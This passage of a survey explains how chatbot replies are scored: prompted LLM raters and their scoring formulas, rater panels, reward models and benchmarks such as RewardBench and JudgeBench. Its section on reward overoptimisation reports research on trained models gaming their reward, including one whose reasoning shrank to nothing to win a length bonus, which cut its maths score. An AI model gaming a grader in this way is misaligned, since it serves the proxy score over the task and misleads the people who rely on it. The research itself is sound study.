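Few researchers adopted the new metrics. The workshop report attributes this largely to the difficulty of comparing results with earlier work, since a team that switches to a new metric has to run it on older chatbots too or give up the comparison. The same problem helps keep BLEU in use. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) used language models to extract the evaluation methods from 3,334 papers on text generation published between 2020 and 2025, and found that BLEU was still the most common automatic metric in papers on dialogue. The share of all the papers that used LLM raters rose from under 1% before 2023 to 46% in 2025, but researchers mostly used these raters alongside the older metrics, not in place of them.

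For a while, trained metrics were also used as parts of larger systems. *On the Benchmarking of LLMs for Open-Domain Dialogue Evaluation* (Mendonça, Lavie and Trancoso, 2024) describes one that combined trained networks with scores from GPT-3.5 and won every track of the 2023 DSTC competition on dialogue metrics. In the 2025 competition, which was about whole conversations, one team trained small networks partly on the FED ratings. *Overview of Dialog System Evaluation Track* (Mendonça, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the organisers' baseline, a prompted Llama model with 8 billion parameters, still came first, but its average correlation was only 0.17.

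The old human ratings have remained more useful than the metrics. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) test LLM raters on the FED replies and both USR sets, among other data. *Who can we trust?* (2026) uses the Topical-Chat ratings to test panels of LLM raters.

The replies in these sets, however, are badly out of date. In one example Mendonça and colleagues take from the FED set, someone says they are chatting with clients on the internet, and the other speaker asks what kind of service they provide. The chatbot Mitsuku replies, "Is there only one?" GPT-4 gave this 2 out of 5 overall, and gave 4 and 5 to new replies from two language models. When three annotators checked 100 conversations written by GPT-3.5, they found contradictions and lapses of common sense but no problems with fluency. So a rater can do well on the old sets by catching mistakes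 that current chatbots rarely make.

*MEDAL* (Mendonça, Lavie and Trancoso, 2025) is a newer test built from 600 conversations in six languages, with replies from eight more recent chatbot models. Its human ratings apply to whole conversations, so it can't replace the older datasets for testing metrics that score single replies.

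## How a language model is prompted to rate a reply

A developer using an LLM as a rater describes a quality in ordinary language in the prompt, and the model returns a rating. To measure a different quality, the developer rewrites the prompt. The trained metrics of 2017 to 2021 could measure only what they were trained to measure, so a developer had to train a new metric for anything else.

### From prompt to rating

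A rater prompt usually contains the context, the reply, a definition of the quality dimension and a rating scale. It may also include a reference reply, a checklist or a few examples with their ratings. Here is a short prompt, written for illustration:

> Rate how helpful a chatbot's reply is, on a scale from 1 to 5.
>
> 1 means wrong or useless, 3 means correct but missing something the user needs, and 5 means correct and complete.
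>
> The user asked, "Can I take ibuprofen and naproxen together?" and the chatbot replied, "No, pick one of them."
>
> Helpfulness (number only):

The model continues this text as it would any other. It calculates a probability for every possible next token and outputs one token, for example "4". A program then reads the digit and stores it as the reply's score.

If the developer also wants reasons, the program has to find the score inside a longer text, so the prompt usually specifies a format for the score. In *G-VEval* (2024), a metric for image and video captions, the model gives its reasons first and then writes the score between dollar signs. *Unified Preference Optimization* (2024) takes the last character of the output as the score, which would fail if the model added a full stop.

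*G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) introduced one of the best-known early methods, which adds evaluation steps to the prompt. A model writes the steps from the task and the criterion. One step, for example, is to read the conversation carefully before rating the reply. The same steps go into the prompt for every reply, so they are extra instructions rather than reasoning about a particular reply. Developers should check the steps before using them, because they can conflict with the rest of the prompt. In the published prompt for rating how engaging a reply is, the steps ask for a brief explanation of the rating, but the form at the end allows only a score.

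### Turning the output into a score

The simplest score is the number the model writes. A five-point scale then allows only five scores, so many replies tie. Liu and colleagues noticed that ties become more common because, on some tasks, models give nearly everything the same rating, such as 3, and because models usually write whole numbers even when the prompt asks for decimals.

Suppose the developer also tests a fuller reply to the question about painkillers: "No. They are the same type of drug, and taking both makes stomach bleeding more likely." The model might also give this reply a 4, although its probabilities for the two replies are quite different. The probabilities below are made up.

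| Reply | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No, pick one of them." | 0 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 3.70 |
| The fuller reply | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 4.35 |

G-Eval uses these probabilities to calculate an expected value:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} p(s_i) \times s_i$$

Here $s_1$ to $s_n$ are the possible ratings and $p(s_i)$ is the probability the model gives to $s_i$. The short reply scores 0.05 × 2 + 0.30 × 3 + 0.55 × 4 + 0.10 × 5 = 3.70. The fuller reply scores 4.35, so the two no longer tie. If the model gives some probability to tokens that aren't ratings, the developer can first divide each rating's probability by the total for all the ratings.

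Token probabilities aren't available for some commercial models, and they weren't for GPT-4 when Liu and colleagues ran their tests. So they had GPT-4 rate each reply 20 times and estimated the probabilities from the results, which amounts to averaging the 20 ratings. This only works if the model chooses its tokens with some randomness, because otherwise every run gives practically the same number. The average is also less precise than a score calculated from the real probabilities. For the short reply above, an average of 20 runs would typically be off by about 0.16, enough to swap the order of two replies of similar quality.

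Picking tokens at random makes a single rating noisier. In *LLM-Eval*, Lin and Chen (2023) compared a rater that always outputs the most probable token with one that picks at random from the more probable ones. The average Spearman correlation with human ratings was 0.38 for the first and 0.33 for the second.

Liu and colleagues tested the expected value on summaries, not conversations. Using it raised the average Spearman correlation from 0.35 to 0.40 for GPT-3.5, but only from 0.50 to 0.51 for GPT-4. GPT-4's Kendall correlation fell from 0.45 to 0.42. They attribute the drop to the many ties in the plain scores, because ties can spare a rater from being penalised for the hardest comparisons.

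Another option is to ask a yes-or-no question, such as "Is this reply helpful?", and compare the probabilities of the two answers:

$$\text{score} = \frac{p(\text{yes})}{p(\text{yes}) + p(\text{no})}$$

If "yes" has a probability of 0.63 and "no" has 0.27, the score is 0.63/(0.63 + 0.27) = 0.70. Dividing by the sum excludes the remaining 0.10, which belongs to other tokens. Exact ties are rare, but the score measures the model's confidence in "yes" rather than the quality of the reply. A reply that clearly meets the standard for helpfulness but does no more could score 0.99, and so could an excellent one.

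*GPTScore* (Fu, Ng and colleagues, 2023) doesn't ask for a rating at all. The prompt describes the task and the desired quality, for example by asking for a fluent and grammatical summary, and the score is the average log-probability of the text that the developer wants to evaluate:

$$\text{GPTScore}(r) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m} \log p(r_t \mid r_{<t},\ \text{prompt})$$

Here $r_t$ is the *t*-th of the reply's *m* tokens, and $r_{<t}$ is everything before it. If a reply has three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, the logarithms are −0.69, −1.39 and −0.22, and the score is −0.77. Ties are again very rare because the scale is continuous. However, a text can also be probable because it is common, so the score may favour the same bland replies that do well on word-overlap metrics. For conversations, Fu and colleagues instead wrote the prompt as a yes-or-no question that includes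 the definition of the quality dimension.

### The first results on conversations

These methods correlated better with the same human ratings than the older metrics did. On the FED replies, which had been difficult for all the older metrics, GPTScore's Spearman correlation averaged 0.38 over eight quality dimensions when it used its best model, an early version of GPT-3. The average was 0.26 for DynaEval and 0.12 for FED. With a later version of GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained further on human feedback, GPTScore reached only 0.33.

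G-Eval's scores had an average correlation of 0.59 with the human ratings in Topical-Chat, taken over four dimensions. The average was 0.42 for UniEval, a trained metric that answers questions about the text, and 0.40 for USR. GPT-3.5 did as well as GPT-4 on this dataset, so Liu and colleagues concluded that it is relatively easy.

LLM-Eval, which used an early version of Claude, averaged 0.47 on overall ratings from six of the datasets in Yeh and colleagues' comparison, while the best older metric, DEB, averaged 0.33. On the FED replies, LLM-Eval scored 0.51. On GRADE's DailyDialog set, however, DEB scored 0.36 and LLM-Eval scored 0.32 to 0.35.

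All these results date from 2023, and many of the replies came from weak chatbots, so agreement may differ on newer replies. The same designs are still in use.

### One quality dimension or several

G-Eval rates one dimension per prompt, while LLM-Eval rates all of them in a single output. In an example from Lin and Chen, someone is warned not to give their cat too much cream and replies that it is only a little, as a treat. The reply scores 3.0 for appropriateness, 2.5 for content, 4.0 for grammar and 2.0 for relevance. The relevance score seems low for such a direct answer.

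Rating all dimensions at once requires far fewer outputs. With four dimensions and 20 runs for each, G-Eval needs 80 GPT-4 outputs per reply, while LLM-Eval needs one. But the model writes the scores one after another, so a low score for the first dimension can lower the later ones.

Mendonça and colleagues came closest to comparing the two methods directly. They tested G-Eval, LLM-Eval and a plain prompt of their own, which like LLM-Eval covers all dimensions at once, on 100 conversations written by GPT-3.5. With GPT-4 as the rater, all three had a Spearman correlation of 0.38 with people's overall ratings. With GPT-3.5, the correlations were 0.27 for G-Eval, 0.24 for LLM-Eval and 0.19 for the plain prompt, but with so few conversations these differences could easily be due to chance. The annotators rated whole conversations, so the result may not hold for single replies.

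Fu and colleagues tried naming several qualities in the same question. When they asked a version of GPT-3 only whether a reply was interesting, its scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.37 with people's ratings of interestingness. Asking whether the reply was interesting, engaging and specific raised this to 0.49, and adding "correct" and "relevant" raised it to 0.51. Adding three more qualities made no difference. People who find a reply interesting probably also tend to rate it as specific and relevant, so scores from the longer question predict their ratings better. However, those scores are worse for identifying replies that are interesting but wrong.

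### Scales, examples and references

A finer scale should reduce ties, but the evidence that it helps is mixed. Lin and Chen tested two scales, one from 0 to 5 with one decimal place and one from 0 to 100 in whole numbers. The average correlation on the six datasets was 0.47 for both. In *G-VEval*'s preliminary tests on captions, scores from 0 to 100 agreed with human judgements better than whole numbers from 1 to 5. These findings are compatible, because Lin and Chen's shorter scale already had 51 possible values.

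Examples with ratings show the model how strict to be. Fu and colleagues tested such examples on translations and found that they helped some models but not others. With twelve examples in the prompt, an early version of GPT-3 improved from 0.33 to 0.39 on overall quality. The version trained on human feedback stayed at 0.33. A single example sometimes made the smallest model worse, which Fu and colleagues attribute to the one-sided picture that one example gives.

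Adding a reference reply made little difference to LLM-Eval's correlation with human ratings on average, but the effect varied greatly between datasets. On the 0 to 5 scale, the correlation fell from 0.60 to 0.44 on the ConvAI2 set and rose from 0.41 to 0.46 on the Twitter exchanges in DSTC6. In casual chat, the one-to-many problem may make a reference misleading. A reference should be more useful for factual questions, because it lets the model check facts it otherwise couldn't.

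The overall wording of the prompt also affects how well the ratings agree with human judgements. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DRE*, ran two published rater prompts, both with GPT-3.5. On replies to everyday conversations, the Spearman correlations with human ratings were 0.41 for G-Eval's prompt and 0.58 for the other. On Topical-Chat, they were almost equal, at 0.67 and 0.66. The better prompt on one dataset may therefore not be better on another.

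### Reasoning before the score

Asking for reasons before the score can help the model detect mistakes, and the reasons help people check the rating. But it can bring back the problem of ties. Once the model has written that a reply "deserves a 4", nearly all the probability is likely to fall on 4, so taking the expected value does little to break ties.

In *End-to-End Chatbot Evaluation with Adaptive Reasoning and Uncertainty Filtering*, Dang, Le and Nguyen (2026) tested how much reasoning helps when the rater has a reference answer. Six models labelled a chatbot's answers to 300 questions about Vietnamese news articles as correct, incorrect or not given. "Not given" meant that the chatbot declined to answer or its answer was irrelevant. Three annotators supplied the true labels.

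In the simplest version, the model gave a label straight away. In the second, it answered a fixed series of questions, such as whether the answer left anything out and whether that changed the meaning. In the third, it chose up to three questions of its own. The table shows accuracy, averaged over the three labels.

| Rater | Label only | Fixed questions | Free reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
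| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4o | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| o1-mini | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.78 |

Average accuracy across the six raters was 0.82 for the label alone, 0.85 with fixed questions and 0.82 with free reasoning. Free reasoning helped Gemini 1.5 Flash a lot but made GPT-4o worse. GPT-4o became better at spotting incorrect answers, but its accuracy on the "not given" cases fell from 80% to 53%. There were only 31 of these cases, so the drop amounts to about eight labels. All six raters are now old models, and the results may not carry over to current ones, which often reason before answering regardless of the prompt.

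With free reasoning, the model also output a confidence score from 0 to 1 at each step, and Dang and colleagues multiplied these scores to decide which labels a person should check. In one case, the reference described 2,584 silver coins from 1066 to 1068, but the chatbot mentioned only "silver coins". The model's scores at three steps were 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. Their product was 0.105, so the case went to a person. The annotators also disagreed about this case.

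GPT-4o mini sent more cases for checking when it could take more steps. Dang and colleagues suggest that deeper reasoning made it more cautious, but multiplying more steps together lowers the total even if each step's value stays the same. Three steps at 0.9 give 0.73, and five give 0.59.

### Checklists for a single reply

A general criterion such as "helpful" leaves the rater to work out what a good reply to a particular message would contain. A checklist, also called a rubric, lists this as yes-or-no items.

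*Audio MultiChallenge* (Gosai, Vuong and colleagues, 2025) uses such checklists to test voice chatbots. Contributors spoke with a chatbot until it made a clear mistake, such as forgetting an earlier instruction. They then broke down the ideal final reply into separate requirements, each of which had to concern both the ability being tested and the user's last message. One requirement is that the reply avoid mentioning leather products. The benchmark has 1,712 requirements for 452 conversations, about four each.

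To validate the method, human annotators and six LLM raters judged replies against the same checklist items. Cohen's kappa between each rater and the annotators ranged from 0.77 for DeepSeek V3.1 to 0.87 for o4-mini, which is very high. The items were narrow questions that mostly have a definite answer, so the raters may not agree with people as closely on how good a reply is overall. All six raters used the checklists, so the figures also don't show how much the checklists improved agreement.

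A reply passes only if it meets every item on its list, so small error rates on single items can add up. The raters' verdicts matched the annotators' on up to about 93% of items. At that rate, a list of four items would have about a 25% chance of at least one wrong verdict if errors were independent. Requiring every item also gives chatbots lower scores than averaging the items does. Gemini 3 Pro Preview met 83% of the items on average but passed only 55% of the conversations.

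A checklist only covers what its writer thought of. The raters in this study read the text of each reply, not the audio, so a reply in a completely unsuitable tone of voice could still pass. Chatbots that gave longer replies also tended to meet more checklist items. But Gosai and colleagues had included items that penalise unwanted content, and when they read the Gemini models' replies, they found no evidence that length was the main reason for those models' high scores.

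Writing checklists by hand takes far more work than writing one general prompt, so checklists make most sense for a fixed set of test conversations that a developer will reuse many times.

### Comparing two replies

LLM raters can also choose between two replies. In *Unified Preference Optimization*, GPT-4 Turbo gives a very brief reason and then writes "1" or "2" for the better reply. The replies appear in random order because their order can affect the verdict. In *PopAlign* (2024), the rater first writes its own answer to the user and then compares both replies with it. The rater chooses from five verdicts, ranging from "A is significantly better" to "B is significantly better", with a tie in the middle. Its own answer works like a reference reply, so if that answer is wrong, the rater may mark down a correct reply.

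Comparing replies directly avoids the problem of a coarse scale. Unless the prompt allows ties, the model has to choose between two replies even if both would get a 4. Direct comparison suits a developer who wants to know whether a new version of a chatbot is better than the old one.

The number of comparisons also increases quickly with the number of chatbots. Rating ten chatbots' replies to one message takes ten ratings, but comparing every pair takes 45 comparisons, or 90 if the rater sees each pair in both orders. The advantage people showed when comparing images in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* may not hold for language models comparing replies.

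### Combining several raters

A panel of several models, like the one in *MedMeta*, combines their scores by averaging or by majority vote. Averaging reduces ties, because the average of three whole-number ratings can fall on thirds of a point.

How much a panel improves accuracy depends on whether its members make the same mistakes. Suppose each of *k* raters has errors with variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two raters have a correlation of $\rho$. The variance of the panel's average error is then

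$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1 - \rho}{k}\right)$$

If the errors are independent ($\rho$ = 0), three raters reduce the typical error by 42%. If $\rho$ is 0.6, they reduce it by only 14%, and no number of raters could reduce it by more than 23%. Models from different developers may share fewer errors than several copies of the same model. A panel also isn't always worth the cost. Gosai and colleagues tested six raters but then used only o4-mini, whose ratings had agreed best with people's.

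### Guiding a large model with a small one

DRE combines an LLM rater with a small trained metric like those of the previous generation. Zhao and colleagues had found that the two make different mistakes. On DailyDialog++, GPT-4 recognised 97% of misleading replies but accepted only 80% of good ones, probably because good replies vary so much. A small model (66 million parameters) trained on the same kind of data recognised 90% of the misleading replies and 92% of the good ones.

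The small model produces two numbers for each reply: its distance from the context, $s_d$, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and the probability that it is a good reply, $s_p$. DRE uses them in two ways. It first puts them in the large model's prompt as a hint, together with information about how accurate the small model is. The large model then gives the reply a score and states how much the hint influenced it. Finally, DRE multiplies the large model's score by a coefficient:

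$$s_c = 1 - s_d + s_p$$

If $s_d$ is 0.2 and $s_p$ is 0.9, the coefficient is 1.7, and a score of 3 from the large model becomes 5.1. If $s_d$ is 0.8 and $s_p$ is 0.3, the coefficient is 0.5, and the same score becomes 1.5. The paper's description also multiplies the result by the stated influence, but its final equation leaves this out.

Zhao and colleagues tested each part separately. The table shows Spearman correlations with human ratings of 600 replies from DailyDialog++.

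| Large model | Alone | With hint | With coefficient | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.65 |

The hint alone lowered agreement for Claude and Gemini. The coefficient accounted for most of the improvement in the three commercial models, but barely improved agreement for the three open ones. Using both gave the best result for every model.

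However, the small model alone reached 0.67, so adding a large model improved on it by 0.04 at most. The test also favoured the small model, which had been trained on good and misleading replies of the same kind. In a harder test, Zhao and colleagues trained the small model only on DailyDialog++ and used it with the three open models on PersonaChat and Topical-Chat. The full method's Spearman correlations were still 0.01 to 0.09 higher than those of the large models alone.

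## Reward models and raters trained on human preferences

A reward model learns to rate replies from examples, usually pairs of replies in which one was preferred to the other, whereas a prompted language model follows written instructions. Developers mostly use reward models to train chatbots, but a reward model needs only the context and the reply, so it can also serve as a reference-free metric.

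### From preferences to a score

Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model by replacing the part that predicts the next token with one that outputs a single number. The model takes the context *c* and the reply *r* together as input, and the number is the reply's score, *s*(*c*, *r*).

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, give the standard formula for turning two scores into a predicted preference. It comes from a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry:

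$$P(r_1 \succ r_2 \mid c) = \frac{e^{s(c,\,r_1)}}{e^{s(c,\,r_1)} + e^{s(c,\,r_2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s(c,\,r_1) - s(c,\,r_2))}}$$

The left-hand side is the probability that a person prefers the first reply, and this probability depends only on the gap between the scores. A gap of 0 means 50%, a gap of 1 about 73%, a gap of 2 about 88% and a gap of 3 about 95%.

Training adjusts the model to make the observed preferences as probable as possible. For a preferred reply $r^+$ and a rejected reply $r^-$, the loss is

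$$L = \log\left(1 + e^{s(c,\,r^-) - s(c,\,r^+)}\right)$$

In the painkiller example, suppose the model gives "No, pick one of them" a score of 1.4 and "You should take both" a score of 0.4. The gap is 1, so the model predicts that 73% of people would prefer the first reply. If the person who compared them preferred the first, the loss is 0.31, and training widens the gap slightly. If that person preferred the second, the loss is 1.31, and training pushes the scores more strongly towards the opposite order. This loss keeps shrinking as the preferred reply's lead grows but never reaches zero, whereas RUBER's margin loss is zero once the lead is large enough.

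### Why the scores have no fixed zero

Adding 10 to both scores in the example would leave the gap, the prediction and the loss unchanged. A zero or negative score therefore has no particular meaning. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a constant error does not change the ranking.

The constant can also differ from one message to another. Each training pair contains two replies to the same message, so the loss never compares replies to different messages, such as an answer about painkillers and a poem. Using one network to score every reply may keep scores roughly comparable across messages, but the training doesn't require it. The made-up scores below show what can go wrong.

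| Message | Reply | Human rating | Reward model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Painkillers | A | 4 | 5 |
| Painkillers | B | 2 | 4 |
| Poem | C | 5 | −1 |
| Poem | D | 3 | −2 |

The model ranks the two replies to each message correctly, yet its Pearson correlation with the ratings across all four replies is −0.29. A low turn-level correlation can therefore understate how well a reward model chooses between replies to the same message. Two chatbots can still be compared by their average scores if both answered the same messages, since the constants cancel out, but blocking every reply below a fixed score is riskier.

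Some reward models learn from ratings instead of pairs, which gives their scores a scale. One of them, ArmoRM, learned from 569,000 examples with ratings on up to 19 attributes, such as helpfulness and coherence.

A single score also hides disagreement between people. In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) looked at replies that several people had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4. For 43% of the replies, the highest and lowest ratings were at least two points apart. A predicted preference of 50% could mean that everyone finds two replies equally good, or that half the raters strongly prefer each one. Their reward model generates many possible scores for each reply. Excluding the 30% of helpfulness comparisons in which the model was least certain raised its accuracy from 81% to 88%.

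### Where the preferences come from

DialogRPT, introduced in *Dialogue Response Ranking Training with Large-Scale Human Feedback Data* (2020), was an early model of this kind for conversation. Its developers trained versions of GPT-2 on 133 million pairs based on feedback from Reddit users, such as upvotes. They combined these with a model that judged how human-like a reply was, then used the combination to re-rank machine-written replies. People liked the replies better after re-ranking. The probability a language model gave a reply was a poor predictor of the feedback it would get.

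Reddit feedback is free to collect, but a joke can easily get more upvotes than a correct answer. Later developers used smaller, more carefully chosen datasets. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) describes several of the resulting models. A widely used one from the company Skywork learned from about 80,000 pairs. InternLM2-7B-Reward learned from more than 2.4 million, some labelled by people and some produced by AI, so a reward model may have learned partly from another model's preferences.

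### Raters that write before they score

*Prometheus* (2023) trained a language model to rate by a written rubric. The model's prompt contains the user's instruction, the reply, a reference answer that deserves a 5, and a description of what each score from 1 to 5 means. The model writes feedback and then gives a whole-number score. Each score has a stated meaning, unlike a Bradley-Terry score, and the criterion is as easy to change as in any other rater prompt. Several other fine-tuned raters followed, trained on either crowd workers' preferences or GPT-4's judgements.

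Developers have since used reinforcement learning to train raters that reason before giving a verdict. The rater judges the same pair of replies several times, writing out its reasoning and ending with a verdict each time. Correct verdicts earn a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, and training makes the reasoning that led to correct verdicts more likely. A common version called GRPO subtracts the average reward for the pair from each reward, then divides by the standard deviation. If six of eight verdicts are correct, the average is 0.75 and the standard deviation 0.43, so a correct verdict counts as +0.58 and a wrong one as −1.73.

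In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that raters trained this way learned to list criteria, write their own reference answer and recheck whether each reply was correct. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) used the same approach to train a 4-billion-parameter model to choose the better of two stories. Its accuracy rose from 60% to 83%, compared with only 65% when it was trained to imitate a larger model's reasoning. The "correct" choices came from a 32-billion-parameter rater, which agreed with Reddit users' votes 79% of the time. Because the method rewards only the verdict, faulty reasoning that reaches the right choice receives the same reward as sound reasoning.

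### How researchers test them

Most tests check how often a rater picks the better reply.

| Test | Task | What makes a reply right | Accuracy from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench (2024) | Choose between two replies | Existing preference data and checks of correctness | 50% |
| RewardBench 2 (2025) | Find the one good reply among four | Mostly checks by code, language models and people | 25% |
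| JudgeBench (2024) | Find the correct one of two replies, shown in both orders | A known answer | 25% or 50% |
| PPE, preference part (2024) | Choose between two replies | A person's choice | 50% |

The first *RewardBench* (2024) covered chat, reasoning and safety, but the best models soon scored up to 97% on its reasoning questions. Its successor has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished messages from real users. Leading models scored at least 20 points lower on it. The prompts cover factual accuracy, precise instructions, maths, safety, staying on topic and questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. On these last questions, a reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one without strongly favouring any right answer.

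Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) designed *JudgeBench* so that raters couldn't tell the answers in a pair apart by style. They had GPT-4o answer difficult questions several times and kept the questions it sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. This gave 350 pairs on knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding, each with a correct and an incorrect answer from the same model. A rater sees each pair in both orders and fails the pair if its two judgements conflict.

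That rule explains the two guessing levels. A reward model scores each reply separately, so its choice is the same in both orders and guessing gives 50%. A rater that guesses afresh each time is right in both orders only 25% of the time. Prometheus 2, a later version of Prometheus, scored 35% to 40%, which is below 50% but may partly reflect inconsistent choices. A Skywork reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B scored 62%, while Llama 3.1 8B itself scored 41% when prompted. Some of that gap is probably because the prompted model's choice can change with the order of the replies, while the reward model's can't.

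Scores on JudgeBench have risen quickly. In the original study, five reward models scored 59% to 64%, GPT-4o with a detailed prompt scored 57%, and the reasoning model o3-mini reached 81%. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports 88.3% for a rater trained to write out its verdict. When outputs were limited to 4,096 tokens, the rater's score fell to 83.7% because some outputs ended before the verdict.

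An 8-billion-parameter reward model from Skywork scored highest on RewardBench 2 in the 2025 study, averaging 84.1%. It was 98% accurate at judging whether replies stayed on topic, but only 66% accurate at judging whether they followed precise instructions, such as answering without a particular letter. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 79.5% but was much better at maths (90% against 78%).

Published scores on this test aren't always comparable. Malik and colleagues tried two prompts for each language model and reported the better result. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) left out the questions with several right answers and set aside 500 of the remaining cases for improving its raters. Training data can also overlap with a test. Skywork removed 4,957 pairs from one dataset because they matched RewardBench prompts.

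Newer tests cover cases that these leave out. *Long-form RewardBench* (2026) tests reward models on long answers. Prompted language models beat conventional reward models on reasoning but were only average on most other subsets. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether a model can predict a particular user's preferences. The best frontier model in that study, Gemini 3 Flash, scored below 76% in every domain.

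### Preferred is not the same as correct

People can prefer a wrong answer, especially if it is well written and hard to check. A rater may therefore judge correctness well but predict preference badly, or the reverse. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) introduced PPE, which tests correctness and preference separately. The table shows some accuracy figures that Wang and colleagues published in September 2026, mostly for models from 2024 and 2025.

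| Model | Human preference (PPE) | Correctness (JudgeBench) | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 70.6% | 73.4% | 78.2% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 64.2% | 65.8% | 76.7% |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 52.3% | 57.5% | 76.7% |
| GPT-4o (prompted) | 67.7% | 59.8% | 64.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (prompted) | 67.3% | 64.8% | 64.7% |

Nemotron and QRM have the same score on RewardBench 2, but QRM predicts people's choices only slightly better than chance. GPT-4o scores almost 12 points below QRM on RewardBench 2 but 15 points above it on human preference. The preference column is therefore the better one to check first for a developer who wants a stand-in for human ratings.

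Agreement with preferences also depends on the topic and the reward model. *DualEval* (2026) tested two reward models on users' votes from a chatbot arena, leaving out ties.

| Domain | Pairs | Company's own reward model | Public reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 195 | 73.9% | 57.3% |
| Maths | 120 | 87.5% | 70.8% |
| Miscellaneous | 200 | 71.5% | 65.5% |
| General | 376 | 74.2% | 59.6% |

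With so few pairs, each figure has a margin of error of roughly five to eight points, but the company's model was ahead in every domain. Both models did best on maths, probably because users there tend to prefer the correct answer. The figures for the company's model are close to those Chang and colleagues found for two other reward models on similar votes.

### When the score becomes the target

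Developers can use a reward model to improve a chatbot in two main ways. In best-of-*N* selection, the chatbot writes *N* replies and the user sees the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Both methods favour good replies, but also replies that the reward model overrates. The more strongly a developer optimises for a high score, the more the overrated replies matter. ADEM showed the same problem when people gave low ratings to the Twitter replies it scored highest.

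Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how this happens. They would have needed a huge number of human labels, so they used a "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained other reward models on its preferences, optimised against those, and checked the results with the gold model. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed this curve:

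$$R = \sqrt{K}\,(\alpha - \beta \log \sqrt{K})$$

*K* is the KL divergence, which measures how far the chatbot's replies have moved from those it gave before training. The constants α and β depend on the sizes of the reward model and its training set. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.4, the gold score is 1.0 when √*K* is 1, peaks at 1.8 when √*K* is about 4.5, and falls to 0.8 when √*K* is 10. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods that train a chatbot on preferences without a separate reward model.

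The pattern also appears when a prompted rater supplies the reward. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions, with GPT-4o mini grading its answers against checklists. Every 20 steps, both GPT-4o mini and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the model's answers to a separate set of questions. Both scores rose at first, but Claude's peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o mini's kept rising and reached 72%. On science questions, Claude's score fell from 67.5% to about 46% by step 600. Greater strictness could explain why Claude's scores were lower, but not why they fell while GPT-4o mini's rose. No people graded these answers, so the decline in quality is Claude's estimate.

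In 2026, the developers of the *Sovereign, Indic-First* model trained it against a rater given only the final answer, with a bonus for short reasoning. The average length of the model's reasoning fell from 6,020 characters to zero while the rater's score improved. When the developers aimed for a medium length instead, the reasoning still shrank by 60%, and the model's score on AIME, a maths competition, fell by more than 25 points.

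### Accurate raters can be poor trainers

Accuracy on a fixed test only partly predicts how useful a reward model will be. Malik and colleagues tried 113 reward models in best-of-16 selection, and the models' RewardBench 2 scores correlated at 0.87 with average results on seven tasks. In reinforcement learning, however, reward models with scores from about 50% to 68% produced similarly good chatbots. Results were much worse when the reward model and the chatbot came from different base models, even if the reward model had a high test score. *UXBench Pro* (2026) reports that the RMB benchmark also showed only a weak link between accuracy on pairs and later results.

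Raychev and colleagues found that the more accurate kind of rater was often less effective for training story-writing models. Raters that reasoned before giving a verdict were more accurate on fixed pairs of stories at every size tested, but training with raters that gave only a verdict led to higher peak quality in seven of eight settings. One partly trained reasoning rater with 79% accuracy also produced a better story-writing model than a later version with 82%.

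That experiment measured quality with the 32-billion-parameter rater, which also gave only verdicts and may have favoured raters like itself. When a larger model compared the best stories from two of the settings, it preferred those from the verdict-only raters in 42 of 80 cases, close to an even split. High scores also didn't guarantee variety. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the best verdict-only run began with the same line.

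Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, used actual human ratings to study why correlation isn't enough. For a small amount of optimisation, the gain in human ratings is approximately

$$\Delta \approx A\sqrt{K} + BK$$

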